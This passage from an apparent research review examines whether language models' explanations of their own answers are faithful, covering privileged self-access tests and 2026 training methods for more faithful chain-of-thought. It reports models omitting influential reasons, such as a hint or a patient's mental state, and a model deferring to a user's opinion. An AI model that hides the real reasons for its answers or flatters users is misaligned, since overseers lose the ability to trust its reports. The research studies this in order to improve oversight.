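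We would expect these omissions if training discourages models from admitting certain reasons. But an omission alone doesn't show that a model is concealing something. On one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, yet Claude never mentioned it and nearly always cited the vital signs, which affected its answers much less. Claude has no obvious reason to hide this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that changes to sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations of income predictions more likely. It mostly attributes misleading explanations to the difficulty of putting decision criteria into words.

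### Looking for privileged access

An explanation can help people predict a model without revealing anything that only the model could know. To test for privileged access, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
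|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage is statistically clear but small, since the substitutes gave 88 to 95% of the benefit.

The advantage also doesn't require introspection, since models may have learned facts about themselves during training, as Mayne and colleagues point out. In addition, each substitute came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had never studied the model it was standing in for. An outsider who had studied that model might have done better.

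In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE, in which an outside AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` does. After the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

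Each experiment shows whether an edit changes the model's behaviour, so it gives a question with a known answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such questions about Qwen, then did the same with questions about Llama. If models had privileged access to their own workings, each should have predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model could, but neither did.

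Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier tests with planted hints gave conflicting results, and that one of them found privileged access in the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may appear only after more training when the questions are this varied. The two models are also small. For now, the evidence suggests that any privileged access is slight and that a well-informed outsider can also learn much of what a model can report about itself.

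Access to internal activity might not be enough anyway. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's internal activity, including natural language autoencoders, and asked it the same kind of question about Gemma. It gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81% of the time, with or without the tools. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

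### Training models to explain themselves

Several studies from 2026 train models to give more faithful explanations. In Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the training works like this:

1. A model answers a question with a hint in the prompt, writing out its reasoning, and then answers it without the hint.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer without the hint.
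3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the hint's influence.
4. The first model trains on reasoning that leads to correct predictions.

Before training, a reader of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning could detect 12% of the answers that a hint had changed on a set of logic problems. After training, the reader could detect 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training made the model more open about deferring to the user but did not make it defer less. In one case, the untrained model judged a woman's behaviour acceptable without mentioning that the user had already said so. After training, it wrote that the behaviour was probably unacceptable but that it would go along with the user's opinion.

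In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on two models, Llama and Qwen, each with 8 billion parameters. They inserted a word into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the word if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. On the test questions, Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

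Those scores come from data in which half the insertions changed the answer, which makes a high Phi-CCT easier to reach than in ordinary use. Before training, the researchers also labelled which words were influential, and they never updated those labels. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits on their own behaviour. The three studies differ in how far their gains carried over to new tasks:

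| Study | Gains carried over to | Little or no gain on |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | New hints and new datasets | Hints against an answer; questions without hints |
| Cheah and colleagues | New datasets | Most tests with a different kind of insertion |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A new source of prompts; planted hints | Free-text explanations, where results were mixed |

It would be risky to assume that a model trained to report one kind of influence will report others, even closely related ones. Training Qwen3-235B on hints in favour of an answer raised its score on such hints from 34 to 72%, but its score on hints that an answer was wrong rose surprisingly little, from 53 to 57%. When Hase and Potts trained models on varied questions without hints, accuracy rose by only about two points.

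The broader training in Karvonen and colleagues' study generalised further, but even their trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model that had read only the conversation. Free-text explanations are more useful than yes-or-no predictions because they can reveal a cause nobody thought to ask about. After models were trained to write them, their explanations helped weak models predict the explained model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the specific claims in them were often wrong.

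### What carries over from controllers

Controller tests are most relevant to mistakes that models make whether or not they can see the rules. Some models left out reasons when explaining why a request was refused, even though the rules were in the prompt. There is no obvious reason to expect them to be more thorough when explaining their own behavior, where they don't have the rules. Claude's explanation based on vital signs resembles one that blames a full tank for a stopped pump, since both cite what an expert would expect to matter.

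It is also worth asking a model both "why" and "what if" about its own answers. After ordinary supervised training, Cheah and colleagues' models could often identify whether an inserted word had changed their answer, but their explanations still didn't mention it.

A score from a controller test can't be applied to self-explanation. A high score shows that a model can reason from rules it has been given, but not that it has access to its own rules or will report them honestly. A low score doesn't rule out accurate self-explanation, because Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their weights without any rules in the prompt to reason from.

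It would help to measure both abilities in the same models. Karvonen and colleagues came close by training Qwen3-8B to predict itself and, separately, Llama. But they compared yes-or-no predictions, and both of the predicted systems were language models. None of these studies also asked its models to explain a controller.

An experimenter could combine the two by fine-tuning a language model on the pump program's inputs and outputs without showing it the program. Runs of three scans have only 4,096 possible input sequences, so the experimenter could check that the model gives the right output for every one. They would then ask the model why it answered "off" in a particular case.

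The original model would answer the same question twice, once with the program in its prompt and once with only the training examples. If the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with the examples, its answers would contain information about its rule that the original model had not inferred from them. Any shortfall against the original model with the program would show how much worse the fine-tuned model does by having the rule only in its weights. The questions should be about inputs rather than the latch, because a model may reproduce every output without storing anything that corresponds to Run.
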